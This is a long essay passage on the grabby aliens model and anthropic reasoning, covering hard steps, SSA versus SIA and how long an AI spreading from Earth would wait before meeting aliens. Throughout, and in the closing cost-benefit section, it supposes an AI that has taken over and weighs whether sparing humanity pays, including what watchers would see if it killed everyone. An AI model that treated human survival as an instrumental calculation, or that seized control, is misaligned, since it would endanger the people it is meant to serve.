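The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but most of the time in which life could exist seems to lie ahead. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the sun, some about two thousand times longer. Only about 8 per cent of the gas between the stars has turned into stars so far. If planets around small, long-lived stars can support life, a typical civilization should arise much later than humans did.

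The puzzle gets worse if advanced life has to evolve through hard steps, which are stages that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the origin of complex cells are popular candidates. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983.

Suppose a step has the same small chance of happening every year, and would take $a$ years on average, where $a$ is much longer than the time $T$ available. The chance that it happens in time is about $T/a$. If there are $n$ steps like this, and each can begin only after the one before it, the chance that all of them happen in time is about

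$$\frac{T^n}{n!\,a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}.$$

The $n!$ is the number of orders in which $n$ steps can happen, and they must happen in one particular order. For example, two steps that each take 100 billion years on average have about a 1 in 800 chance of both happening in the right order within 5 billion years, and about a 1 in 200 chance within 10 billion. Doubling the time multiplies the chance by $2^n$, which is 4 for two steps and 64 for six. With six steps, a planet that stayed habitable a thousand times as long as another would have $10^{18}$ times the chance, provided the steps were still hard over the longer period.

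Biologists have used the same mathematics for cancer since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and any one cell would usually take much longer than a lifetime to get them. But a body has about 30 trillion cells, so about 40 per cent of people develop cancer. Similarly, many civilizations could arise in a universe with enough planets, even if one is very unlikely to arise on any given planet.

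Hanson and colleagues combined this law with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets stay habitable. They found that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if no planet lasts longer than 10 billion years, roughly the sun's lifetime, six hard steps would put humans among the earliest 11 per cent.

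Planets around small stars may be bad places for life, since many keep one side permanently facing their star and flares may strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that these conditions rule out advanced life only if it has to follow a path much like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for instance, would avoid most of these problems. Hanson and colleagues also found that making small stars much less hospitable wasn't enough to solve the puzzle unless they were almost completely excluded.

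Their own explanation is a deadline. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, nobody can arise later on an untouched planet under an empty sky. Every civilization in humanity's position must then appear early, and humans appear at a fairly ordinary time. (This treats humans as typical of the civilizations that ever find themselves in that position, which is a disputed way to reason.)

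### The number of hard steps

The model built on this explanation has only three parameters. In any region about the size of a galaxy, the chance that a grabby civilization has arisen by time $t$ after the Big Bang is

$$\left(\frac{t}{k}\right)^n,$$

unless another one has already taken the region. The power $n$ reflects the number of hard steps, and the timescale $k$ sets how common grabby civilizations are. All of them expand at the same speed $s$.

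Earth's history gives an estimate of $n$, the number of hard steps. On a planet where all the hard steps happen in time, each takes about $T/(n+1)$ on average, however hard it was, and about the same amount of time is left at the end. Earth's window for complex life is about 5.4 billion years long, with about 1.1 billion remaining. Setting $5.4/(n+1)$ equal to 1.1 gives $n = 3.9$. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and if that was also a hard step, the same calculation with 0.4 gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a cautious middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

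These numbers depend on uncertain estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable. Carter at first thought there were only one or two hard steps, because he assumed that the Earth would stay habitable while the sun kept burning steadily, for about another 5 billion years. Later work shortened that estimate considerably, and Carter (2007) raised the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*. In the latest revision, *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) calculate that land plants could survive for up to 1.86 billion more years, because carbon dioxide may not fall as fast as earlier models implied. They divide the 4.4 billion years that intelligence took to evolve by the time remaining, which lowers the number to about 2.4 hard steps.

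That doesn't directly imply a lower $n$ in the model. The power for a whole galaxy tends to be larger than the power for one planet, because stars keep forming and the number of old planets grows. Some hard steps may also have happened before the Earth existed, if life came from elsewhere, and others may remain before a civilization can cross space.

There might also be no hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that complex cells, animals and humans each had to wait until conditions on the Earth's surface suited them, and were not especially unlikely after that. Humans would then have appeared late in the Earth's habitable period because suitable conditions came late. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have falsified the older model, and the two can be combined. Some steps could still be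 hard, with less time to happen because they had to wait for the right conditions.

### The date and the speed

Nobody has seen a grabby civilization, so Hanson and colleagues estimate how common such civilizations are from the date at which humanity appeared. If humans or their machines ever become grabby, it will probably happen within ten million years, which is almost no time on this scale, so today counts as a date on which a grabby civilization could start. They have no reason to think this date is special, so they treat it as a random draw from all the dates on which such civilizations start. This fixes the rate to within about a factor of two, at least if $n$ is 3 or more.

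The date is evidence even if humans never expand. Hanson and colleagues compare it to standing on a strange planet and sensing that you could jump 1.3 metres. You could infer something about the planet's gravity from that without jumping. But the date is a single data point, and everything the model implies about waiting times depends on it.

The estimate of how fast grabby civilizations expand rests on the fact that astronomers see none. When a typical one starts, others already hold between a third and a half of the universe, and most of those visible from Earth would look larger than the full moon. Seeing none makes sense if they expand nearly as fast as light, because a civilization would then reach a planet soon after becoming visible from it, and would probably already have taken most of the planets from which it could be seen.

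The physicist S. Jay Olson had worked out this effect earlier. The number of expanding civilizations that would have reached Earth by now is proportional to $v^3$, where $v$ is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The number that are visible but have not arrived is proportional to $1-v^3$. In a simplified model, Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, shows that if such civilizations hold a fraction $h$ of the universe, the chance of seeing at least one is

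$$1-(1-h)^{1/v^3-1}.$$

If expanding civilizations hold 40 per cent of the universe, the chance that we would see at least one is 97 per cent if they expand at half the speed of light, 50 per cent at three quarters and 17 per cent at nine tenths. At a third of the speed of light, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 600,000.

Hanson and colleagues give slow speeds a smaller penalty because they allow that humans may have come early, when other civilizations held less of the universe. Rational Animations, a video channel that explained the model, gives an example with eight hard steps: an empty sky is roughly a hundred times as likely if aliens travel at 70 per cent of light speed as at 10 per cent. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

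This inference fails if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that spreading machines might leave only a faint signature, so an empty-looking sky would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues also allow for this. Their model would still apply as long as humans would notice being inside another civilization's territory, but an empty-looking sky would no longer be evidence of how fast civilizations expand.

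Olson's models of expanding civilizations, which go back to *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), take the same general approach. They estimate how often such civilizations appear from the date humanity appeared, and how fast they expand from the fact that we see none in the sky. The main difference is how the rate of appearance changes over time. Olson follows the formation of Earth-like planets and allows several billion years for intelligence to evolve on each, whereas Hanson and colleagues use the steeper rise that comes from hard steps. In Olson's version humans are not very early. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) has them arriving slightly before the average even if nobody ever expanded. Olson's models put the nearest visible territory around a billion light years away, and *The Search for Technosignatures*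 (2026), a review of the field, repeats that figure.

### Running the simulation

To simulate the model, Hanson and colleagues place 100 million candidate origins at random in a box of space and draw a date for each from the power law. They then go through the candidates from earliest to latest and remove any that an earlier civilization's frontier would already have reached. Those that remain are the grabby civilizations. Each expands in all directions, stopping wherever it meets another.

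Early civilizations end up with the most space, and late ones fill the gaps between them. Rational Animations describes one simulation run in which civilizations expand at half the speed of light in a region with 400 million galaxies. After 25 billion years, 87 civilizations have divided up the region, with an average of about 4.6 million galaxies each.

The simulation gives relative times, not dates in years. To convert these to years, Hanson and colleagues treat each surviving origin in turn as humanity's, set its date to 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and rescale all the other dates to match. They average the results over all these choices, so they don't need to pick a value for $k$. For this dating they use only civilizations that see no aliens when they start, because humanity sees none.

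If an alien frontier would eventually reach Earth, and Earth sends out its own frontier now at the same speed, the two would meet in about half the time the aliens would have taken to arrive. Aliens who would otherwise arrive in 2 billion years would meet an AI from Earth in about 1 billion. The actual calculation uses coordinates that expand with the universe, then converts the results to ordinary years.

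That conversion leaves out the recent acceleration of cosmic expansion. Hanson and colleagues tried an approximation that follows the actual expansion more closely and found that it has much the same effect as a larger $n$, which would make meetings happen sooner.

### When they would meet

A civilization from Earth could meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Most of these galaxies are tiny. The average one has about 100 million stars, about a thousandth as many as the Milky Way, so each final territory would contain as many stars as 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways.

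They give exact figures for two cases. Waits are counted from when a civilization starts, and starting dates are counted from the Big Bang.

| | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until meeting, at half light speed with $n=6$ | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Wait until meeting, at three quarters of light speed with $n=12$ | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |
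| Starting date, at half light speed with $n=6$ | 9.0 billion years | 15.3 billion years | 21.2 billion years |
| Starting date, at three quarters of light speed with $n=12$ | 10.2 billion years | 13.5 billion years | 16.0 billion years |

Meetings come sooner in the second case because $n$ is larger. When the chance of a civilization appearing rises more steeply with time, more of them start at nearly the same date, before any has spread far enough to prevent the rest. The faster expansion in the second case has almost no effect on the wait. Humanity's date fixes the timing of the whole pattern, so slower civilizations would have to start closer together to fill the universe on the same schedule, and the shorter distances would cancel out the lower speed. Halving the speed would, however, shrink the final territories to an eighth of their volume.

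The table probably understates how long an AI from Earth would wait to meet another civilization. It includes every civilization in the simulation, and in the slower case at least three quarters of them can already see another civilization's territory when they start. Humans see none, so the nearest territory is probably farther away than usual.

The meeting would also happen far from Earth. A frontier that travelled at half the speed of light for 488 million years would be more than 240 million light years away. But the AI would probably see the aliens before it met them, because light travels faster than either frontier. If two civilizations start at the same moment and expand at half the speed of light, each can see the other for the last third of the time before they meet. If they expand at three quarters of the speed of light, each can see the other for the last seventh. An AI that had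 stored human genomes or brain scans could therefore wait until it saw aliens coming and still have tens or hundreds of millions of years to rebuild people.

In this model an encounter is practically certain, since grabby civilizations keep expanding until they fill all of space. This result depends on Hanson and colleagues' explanation for why humans are early, which requires the universe to fill up soon. If something else explains why humans are early, grabby civilizations could be far rarer. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), which uses Olson's approach, notes that the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually cut every territory off from the rest, limiting its size. Civilizations that started far enough apart would never meet.

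Expanding civilizations could be filling the universe even without hard steps. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses a simpler model in which every galaxy has the same small chance per year of launching self-copying probes, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes would have reached half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. So expanders could be very rare and still meet. But Kipping doesn't estimate how often such launches happen, so an AI couldn't use his result to work out how long it would have to wait.

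### Quiet civilizations and the ratio R

A grabby civilization presumably starts out as a technological civilization that has not expanded, much like humanity. Most such civilizations may never expand, either because they die out or because they don't want to. Hanson and colleagues use $R$ for the number of non-grabby civilizations per grabby one. This number includes those that later become grabby, so each non-grabby civilization has a $1/R$ chance of becoming grabby.

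People who are optimistic about humanity's future tend to think that $R$ is low. In a Twitter poll run by one author, the median answer for humanity's own chances corresponded to an $R$ of about 2.5. People who hope to find alien signals need $R$ to be high. With six hard steps and expansion at light speed, $R$ has to be over ten thousand before we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in the Milky Way. To expect one there now, $R$ has to be over ten million if such civilizations last a million years on average, or over a hundred million if they last a tenth as long.

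These thresholds are lower if grabby civilizations expand more slowly, because they and the quiet civilizations that go with them must then be closer together. At half the speed of light, the threshold falls to an eighth, or about 1,250, for a civilization to have ever existed in the galaxy, and to a quarter, or about 2.5 million, for one to exist now. These are still large numbers for anyone who thinks humanity has a decent chance of spreading through space. They suggest that an AI leaving Earth would find the rest of the Milky Way empty, without even ruins, unless expansion is very rare among civilizations like ours.

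### Whom an AI would meet first

But the Milky Way is a tiny part of the territory the AI would eventually hold. Across the universe there are $R$ non-grabby civilizations for each grabby one, and in the model every civilization's birthplace ends up inside some grabby territory. An average territory therefore contains the birthplaces of $R$ civilizations, including its owner's. If $R$ is 1,000, the AI should expect to find about 999 others, or their remains.

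Most civilizations in the frontier's path would be long gone by the time it arrived. If the frontier reaches a place when the universe is $t$ years old, a civilization could have arisen there at any time before then. Under the power law, the share that arose within the last $L$ years is about $nL/t$. With $n=6$, a lifetime of a million years and a frontier that arrives at 15 billion years, about one in 2,500 would still exist.

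| $R$ | Other civilizations that arose in an average territory | Still alive when the frontier arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | about 10,000 | 4 |
| 10 million | about 10 million | 4,000 |

If quiet civilizations usually last 100 million years instead of one million, about a hundred times as many would exist at any one time. Some of them might not be weak, since a civilization that had stayed at home for 100 million years could be very hard to conquer there.

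The AI would find many of these places before it met an equal. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so if $R$ is 1,000, the nearest site should be about a tenth of the way to the edge of the AI's territory. An AI that met its first equal after a billion years would reach its first ruins after about 100 million. It wouldn't have found all the sites by first contact, because its nearest neighbour may stop it on one side while it is still expanding on the others. If civilizations started at random places and at the same time, the sphere each held at first contact would average an eighth of the volume of a typical final territory. That sphere would contain over a hundred sites if $R$ were 1,000, but probably one or none besides the civilization's own if $R$ were 10.

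Robin Hanson argues in the blog post *Non-Grabby Legacies* that grabby aliens who pass through this part of space in about a billion years will probably never have met another grabby civilization, and will badly want to know how one might behave. The quiet civilizations they have come across will be among their best evidence. Hanson therefore expects them to devote substantial resources to studying humans, and perhaps to protecting them if any are still alive. He adds that more advanced aliens might have other ways to learn that would be less pleasant for humans. If humans are gone, the aliens could look for remains on the Moon or Mars, which preserve things far better than the Earth's surface.

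This is the modelling argument with humans as the species that someone else finds. If an AI from Earth will care this much about evolved species, humans are worth studying, but they will soon stop being its only example. In the earlier formula, the error in predicting a new species after thoroughly studying $N$ others is $\tau^2(1+1/N)$. If the AI knows humans and one other species, forgetting humans would raise the error from 1.5 to 2 times $\tau^2$. If it knows ten species including humans, forgetting humans would raise the error only from 1.10 to 1.11 times $\tau^2$. Ruins would teach the AI less than living people, but a few living civilizations would make humans much less valuable as examples.

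The AI could also show how it behaves by how it treats weaker civilizations. Its treatment of a helpless planet it found half a billion years after leaving Earth would be better evidence of how it acts when it has nothing to fear than anything it did to its creators early on. An AI that wanted a good reputation could leave such planets alone and might not need humans for that purpose. However, the table suggests that it might not find a living civilization unless $R$ is in the thousands.

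Hanson suggests that quiet civilizations could act as go-betweens. Two grabby civilizations on course to meet might each have received messages from dozens of the same quiet ones, and those messages could shape what each expects of the other. A quiet civilization outside the AI's territory would also be a witness the AI didn't control. It could report how the AI treated planets at its frontier, but it would know little about what happened to humans unless it was close to Earth.

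How much humans matter as evidence thus depends heavily on $R$, and an AI that had begun to expand could learn something about $R$ from its own origin. A civilization like humanity produces an expander with probability $1/R$, so Earth would be a thousand times as likely to produce one if $R$ were 10 as it would be if $R$ were 10,000. Taken by itself, this should lead the AI to expect few other civilizations in its territory, and so to value what it could learn from humans more highly. The self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more observers like oneself, would shift the AI's estimate in the opposite direction.

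## How the estimate changes with other assumptions

An AI leaving Earth would have very little evidence about how many aliens it will meet. It would know when humanity appeared, how long Earth stays habitable, and that the sky looks empty. The estimate it should draw from these facts depends partly on how to reason from one's own existence, which philosophers have debated for decades without agreeing.

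### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Someone using the self-sampling assumption (SSA) reasons as if they were a random member of a chosen class of observers who actually exist. Someone using the self-indication assumption (SIA) gives more credence to worlds that contain more observers in their situation.

Suppose there are two possible universes, equally likely before we consider any evidence. The sparse one has 10 civilizations, 5 of which arise early and see an empty sky, as humans did. The crowded one has 1,000, of which 100 do. Under SSA, we compare the share of civilizations in our situation, which is half in the sparse universe and a tenth in the crowded one. The odds are therefore five to one for the sparse universe, a probability of 83 per cent. Under SIA, we compare the number of civilizations in our situation, which is 5 in the sparse universe and 100 in the crowded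 one. That makes the odds twenty to one for the crowded universe, a probability of 95 per cent.

Both rules have drawbacks. SSA needs a class of observers, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. If the class in the example contained only civilizations that arise early under an empty sky, the share would be 100 per cent in both universes, and the evidence would favour neither universe. SIA doesn't require choosing a class here, but someone who accepts it can become nearly certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is full of people like us.

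### Cook's replication

Hanson and colleagues used SSA without naming it. Tristan Cook tested how much this assumption mattered in his 2022 Center on Long-Term Risk report. He treated eight quantities as uncertain, including the number of hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable, what fraction of civilizations expand, and how fast they do so.

Cook's main set of starting assumptions, or priors, which he calls balanced, has a median of one hard step and a median expansion speed of half the speed of light. He assumes that the longest-lived habitable planets last between 5 billion and 20 trillion years, with a median of about 10 billion, and that at least one civilization in a hundred becomes grabby. These priors imply about one civilization in a volume the size of the observable universe, a figure he chose to agree with earlier estimates. He also tried priors with fewer and with more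 hard steps.

He then updated his estimates to account for when humanity appeared, how long the Earth has been habitable (roughly 4.5 billion years), how long it will remain so (about a billion more), and the absence of visible grabby civilizations. The table gives the resulting chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

| Rule | Fewer hard steps | Balanced | More hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
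| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting only civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting members of grabby civilizations too | 68% | 89% | 95% |

Hanson and colleagues implicitly used the class in the middle row and concluded that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe. Cook used the same rule and class but reached the opposite conclusion.

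Even if aliens exist in the observable universe, an AI may never meet them, because cosmic expansion puts most of that volume out of reach. Anything leaving Earth now could reach at most about 4.5 per cent of it, a region called the affectable universe. If aliens also set out now and both sides travelled at almost the speed of light, they could meet from twice as far apart, which covers eight times the volume, or 36 per cent. At half the speed of light, the figure falls to 4.5 per cent. An AI that shared the observable universe with just one other expander would therefore probably never meet it.

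### Planets that outlast the Sun

Cook disagrees with Hanson's team largely about red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up about three quarters of all stars and can burn for trillions of years. If their planets can't host advanced life, it is much less puzzling that humans appeared so early. Cook's priors allow for this possibility, and an SSA reasoner who accepts it doesn't need grabby civilizations to explain why humans appeared when they did.

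The SSA update strongly favours short-lived planets. Cook tried a prior with only a 0.3 per cent chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. The update raised that chance to 55 per cent, and the chance of being alone was still about 58 per cent. The chance of being alone falls as the assumed minimum lifetime rises. Cook accepts that someone who is certain that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life should expect to share the future with grabby civilizations.

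He also thinks the original argument contains a mistake. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by comparing humans with civilizations on planets that last about as long as the Earth, but they argue that humans are early by comparing them with all civilizations, including those on planets that last far longer. If they used the first group for both, humans would not be especially early, because nearly all the civilizations in that group appear within about the next 50 billion years. If they used all civilizations for both and allowed long-lived planets, the evidence would favour a single hard step, since with more steps almost every civilization would be on a planet that lasts far longer than the Earth.

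Robin Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on Overcoming Bias, that his team had said much the same thing, namely that without a deadline one has to accept either few hard steps or short-lived planets. He attributed Cook's result to priors that favour both, and pointed out that the median planet lasts about 5 trillion years.

Hanson's main argument is that a deadline weakens the update. Without one, a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long as another is 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization if there is one hard step, and 16 million times as likely if there are two. (The post gives eight million, apparently a slip.) Finding ourselves on a short-lived planet is then powerful evidence that long-lived ones are not habitable. With a deadline, the extra time on long-lived planets comes too late to matter, so this evidence disappears. A weaker update towards short-lived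 planets remains either way.

This is a good defence of the deadline as one possible explanation. But Cook's main point still holds, because the date when humanity appeared is evidence of approaching aliens only for someone who already thinks that long-lived planets suit advanced life and that evolution has several hard steps.

Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, argues that the smallest stars probably host no observers like us. He simulated the births and deaths of a million stars and asked which assumptions best predict that humanity appeared early and that it orbits a star like the Sun. The assumption that small stars never produce observers did about 1,600 times better than pure luck and about 70 times better than a deadline for the whole universe, which explains the date but not the star. Kipping's most cautious estimate rules out stars below about a third of the Sun's mass, which is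 roughly two thirds of all stars. He adds that observations of two rocky planets around the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 are consistent with no atmosphere, and that observations of a third are inconclusive.

In an earlier exchange, *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called it only modestly surprising that we orbit a star as big as the Sun, because small stars, though more numerous, have a smaller share of the energy that life could use. That reasoning weakens his argument for a deadline. A comment on the forum version of the Center on Long-Term Risk report noted that if life around long-lived stars is sparser or slower, humans are less unusual, and SSA gives less reason to expect many aliens.

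None of this matters much to someone who uses SIA. Cook's SIA results also favour short-lived planets, but they imply many grabby civilizations whether or not red dwarfs are habitable.

### A universe with 7,000 expanders

Cook drew a million combinations of his eight quantities and looked for the one that best predicts what humans observe. The same combination was the best under both rules. It has five hard steps that take 75 billion years each on average, and no advanced life around red dwarfs. In it, about one civilization in forty becomes grabby, which gives about 7,000 grabby civilizations in each volume the size of the observable universe. They expand at 80 per cent of the speed of light and already hold 22 per cent of space.

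The first aliens become visible from Earth after a median of 1.5 billion years. Assuming that none are visible already, the chance of seeing any in the next century is about one in twenty million, but some are practically certain to have appeared by four billion years from now. An AI that left Earth today at the same speed as the aliens would meet them partway in very roughly a billion years, which is well within the range that Hanson and colleagues give.

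A future like this one is almost certain under SIA but not under SSA. No other combination predicts the evidence better, but Cook's priors include so many universes where aliens are rare that, under SSA, they together outweigh it.

The wait grows quickly as expanders become rarer. In another universe that Cook describes, with about 150 of them instead of 7,000, the median time until one becomes visible is 20 billion years. By then, the accelerating expansion of the universe will have carried many of them out of reach.

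### What an empty sky adds

S. Jay Olson and Toby Ord used SIA in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* to estimate how fast civilizations can expand and how likely a civilization like ours is to do so. If expanders are slow or rare, they leave more room for civilizations like ours, so SIA favours both possibilities. Let $P(v)$ be someone's initial credence that the greatest practical speed is a fraction $v$ of the speed of light, and $P(q)$ their credence that a civilization expands with probability $q$. After the update, these become proportional to

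$$\frac{P(v)}{v^3} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(q)}{q}.$$

Someone who initially thought 10% and 90% of the speed of light were equally likely should end up 99.9% sure of the slower speed.

An empty sky pushes back, because astronomers should see slow expanders if there are many of them. If a survey would notice a fraction $f$ of the visible expanders and it finds none, the credence in each speed becomes proportional to

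$$\frac{P(v)}{v^3 + f(1-v^3)}.$$

In the example, a perfect survey that finds no expanders restores the even split. A poor survey that would catch only a tenth of them still cuts confidence in the slow speed from 99.9 to 88 per cent. An infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies has found none in which a civilization uses more than 85 per cent of the starlight, but Olson and Ord do not settle what fraction of expanders existing data would have revealed.

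Olson and Ord's equations also imply that, if the sky really is empty, expanders already hold on average a share $v^3/(1+v^3)$ of the universe, where $v$ is their expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That share is 42 per cent at nine tenths of the speed of light, 11 per cent at half and 0.1 per cent at a tenth. Hanson and colleagues' estimate of 40 to 50 per cent therefore fits this method only if expansion is very fast.

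Starting to expand changes a civilization's estimate of $q$, although no survey does. A civilization that starts to expand should multiply its credence in each value of $q$ by that value, which exactly cancels the division by $q$ under SIA. An AI that had just left Earth would therefore return to its original beliefs about $R$, which is $1/q$.

### Other objections to the grabby model

Some critics doubt that there are any hard steps. Biologists consider these steps improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but that could have another explanation. For example, a step might have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. Mills and colleagues suggest that changes in the Earth's environment set the pace of evolution instead, though they acknowledge that the timing fits hard steps quite well. Hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced, and the five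 most popular candidates, from the origin of life to the origin of humans, are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, with the longest gap only two or three times the shortest.

Without hard steps, the number of civilizations no longer rises so steeply with time, and the original estimate of when they would meet loses its basis. An AI could still expect company under SIA. In his 2026 model, which has no hard steps, Kipping assumes that civilizations like ours arise in proportion to the rate $\lambda$ at which galaxies launch expanders. The number of civilizations that now find themselves in unoccupied space is then proportional to

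$$\lambda e^{-k\lambda},$$

where $k$ depends on how fast the expanders travel and how long they have had. This is greatest when expanders have filled about 63 per cent of the universe. If fewer galaxies launched expanders, fewer civilizations like ours would arise, and if more did, too little room would be left for them. SSA gives almost no guidance here if all we know is that we live in an unoccupied region. Kipping doesn't project his model into the future, because it leaves out the ageing of stars, so it gives no estimate of the wait.

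Kipping prefers the view that there is no intelligent life around small stars and that civilizations almost never expand. Hanson replied that if intelligence is common on planets like ours, the chance that a civilization expands must be extraordinarily small to explain why we see nobody among some $10^{24}$ stars. He finds this hard to believe, since travel between stars already looks feasible. An AI that was already leaving the solar system would have even more reason to doubt it.

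The astronomer Avi Loeb objected that near-light speeds need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answered that his team inferred high speeds from the empty sky rather than assuming them. An AI could test this by finding out how fast its own ships can go.

*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta 2023) argues that SSA undermines the conclusion Hanson and colleagues drew from it. If it would be surprising not to live around a red dwarf when most observers do, it should be just as surprising not to belong to a grabby civilization, because grabby civilizations will eventually hold most of the universe and presumably most of its observers. Hanson and colleagues avoid this by counting only civilizations that have not yet expanded, but Barta sees no good reason to exclude expanded civilizations while counting the inhabitants of red dwarf systems.

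One possible solution is that grabby civilizations contain hardly any observers. Barta considers machines that spread without anyone living among them, but thinks even a tiny rate of reproduction would produce a huge population over so much space. That conclusion seems premature. A paperclip maximizer has no reason to fill its territory with conscious beings, and if most expanders are like that, humans could be typical observers in a universe that machines are about to fill.

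### Neighbours the model leaves out

All these estimates assume that civilizations start at independent, random places. If microbes can travel between stars, several planets in the Milky Way might have started with the same early life, and an AI might meet its first aliens within a few hundred thousand years instead of a billion. Such an early meeting is less likely if the later steps toward civilization were hard, because the first of these civilizations to expand would then probably be millions of years ahead of the next, which is long enough to take the whole galaxy.

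Expanders might also be present without anyone noticing. A civilization could spread small probes everywhere, leave most stars alone, and intervene only when a newcomer threatened to become a rival. It might do this to hide from enemies, study younger species, or keep its distant outposts from growing strong enough to fight one another.

A single faction that wants more energy could break this silence, so it is hard to believe that everyone would keep it. But the faction might be badly outnumbered, and a civilization that started early enough could enforce the silence across a very large region. Anthropic reasoning also favours quiet expanders over grabby ones, because quiet expanders leave room for many more civilizations like ours. Anyone who relies on SIA to conclude that grabby civilizations exist should give even more weight to quiet ones, unless they have another reason to think quiet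 ones are unlikely. That could be a reason to believe in quiet expanders or to trust SIA less.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a large power station produces in about half a day. At that speed it could cross the galaxy in ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If even one old civilization within reach had sent out probes like this, some should probably be in or near the solar system, but nobody has found any. The paper concludes that no such civilization arose where it could have reached us, since otherwise every one of them must have shown restraint or hidden successfully. It also describes searches for alien artefacts as underdeveloped and recommends looking on the Moon, among the asteroids and in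 stable orbits.

### Watchers near Earth

Miller and avturchin raise the possibility that aliens are already watching us while staying mostly hidden. They think such aliens probably wouldn't let humans create a paperclip maximizer that could consume the galaxy.

If aliens were already watching, there would be no long wait before contact. They would also see what the AI did to humans as it happened, so it couldn't forge the record later.

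However, watchers who stopped the AI to save the galaxy might not care whether it spared humans. The AI might satisfy them by staying in the solar system, even if it killed everyone there, or they might destroy any potential rival, however kind. Miller and avturchin say it is unclear whether the aliens would stop us peacefully or by "total annihilation", which would not help humans. If the watchers do care about people, they have still not stopped any war or famine, although they might intervene to prevent extinction.

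The evidence for watchers is poor. No confirmed artefact or signal points to them, and Kipping notes that a galaxy-wide policy of leaving us alone looks contrived because messages take so long to cross the galaxy. A single old civilization could avoid that problem by building the policy into its probes before launching them. An AI that mined the asteroids would search many of the most likely hiding places, but it would also be doing what the watchers were there to prevent.

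### What better astronomy could settle

An AI with much better telescopes than ours could find out whether planets around red dwarfs keep their atmospheres and whether life has started on any of them. It could also look for faint signs of engineering in distant galaxies. If it found even one expanding civilization, it would know that it wasn't alone, whichever anthropic rule it used.

Astronomical observations cannot show whether SSA or SIA is correct. With Cook's balanced priors, the chance of being alone in the observable universe is 85 per cent under SSA and less than 0.1 per cent under SIA. An AI that gave the two rules equal weight would put the chance of not being alone at about 57 per cent. The table shows how the chance and timing of an encounter depend on each assumption, and whether evidence could settle it.

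| Assumptions | Chance of an encounter | Timing | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grabby model | Practically certain | 200 million to 2 billion years | Data on red dwarfs and hard steps, plus the anthropic rule |
| Cook's priors with SIA | Close to certain | Roughly a billion years in the best-fitting universe | Mainly the rule |
| Cook's balanced priors with SSA | At most 15% | Probably never | The rule, and data on red dwarfs |
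| SSA, with long-lived planets very probably habitable | At most about 42% | No estimate | The rule, and data on red dwarfs |
| No hard steps | High if at least one galaxy in a million has launched expanders | No estimate | Data on how often civilizations arise and expand |
| Quiet expanders in the Milky Way | Unknown | Within a few hundred thousand years | Searches for probes and faint engineering |
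| Watchers in the solar system | Probably small | Already under way | Searches for artefacts near Earth |

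## Weighing the cost of humans against a distant encounter

Even an AI that was sure it would meet aliens would have to decide whether humans were worth keeping until then. Let $p$ be the chance of an encounter in which humans could matter, and $q$ the net chance that living humans improve its outcome. Let $v$ be the size of the improvement, as a share of the AI's resources, and $c$ the share that the AI gives up by sparing humans. Finally, let $d$ be the fraction of a gain's value that is left once the AI has discounted it for the delay. Sparing humans pays if

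$$p\,q\,v\,d > c.$$

Most of the problems with the signalling and modelling arguments affect $q$, the chance that humans help minus the chance that they hurt. Humans count as helping only if a substitute that needs few resources, such as stored brain scans, would not have done as well.

The numbers that follow are only illustrative. Suppose the AI can't choose between SSA and SIA and puts $p$ at a half. Suppose also that $q$ is one in a thousand, $v$ is one per cent and $c$ is one ten-billionth. If the AI doesn't discount the future, the expected benefit is

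$$0.5 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.000005,$$

or five millionths of its resources. That is 50,000 times the cost.

### Discounting

The benefit would arrive very late, though. Take a wait of 488 million years, which is one of the shorter waits in Hanson and colleagues' model. If the AI discounts continuously at a rate $r$ per year, a gain that arrives after $t$ years keeps a fraction $d = e^{-rt}$ of its value. The benefit then equals the cost when

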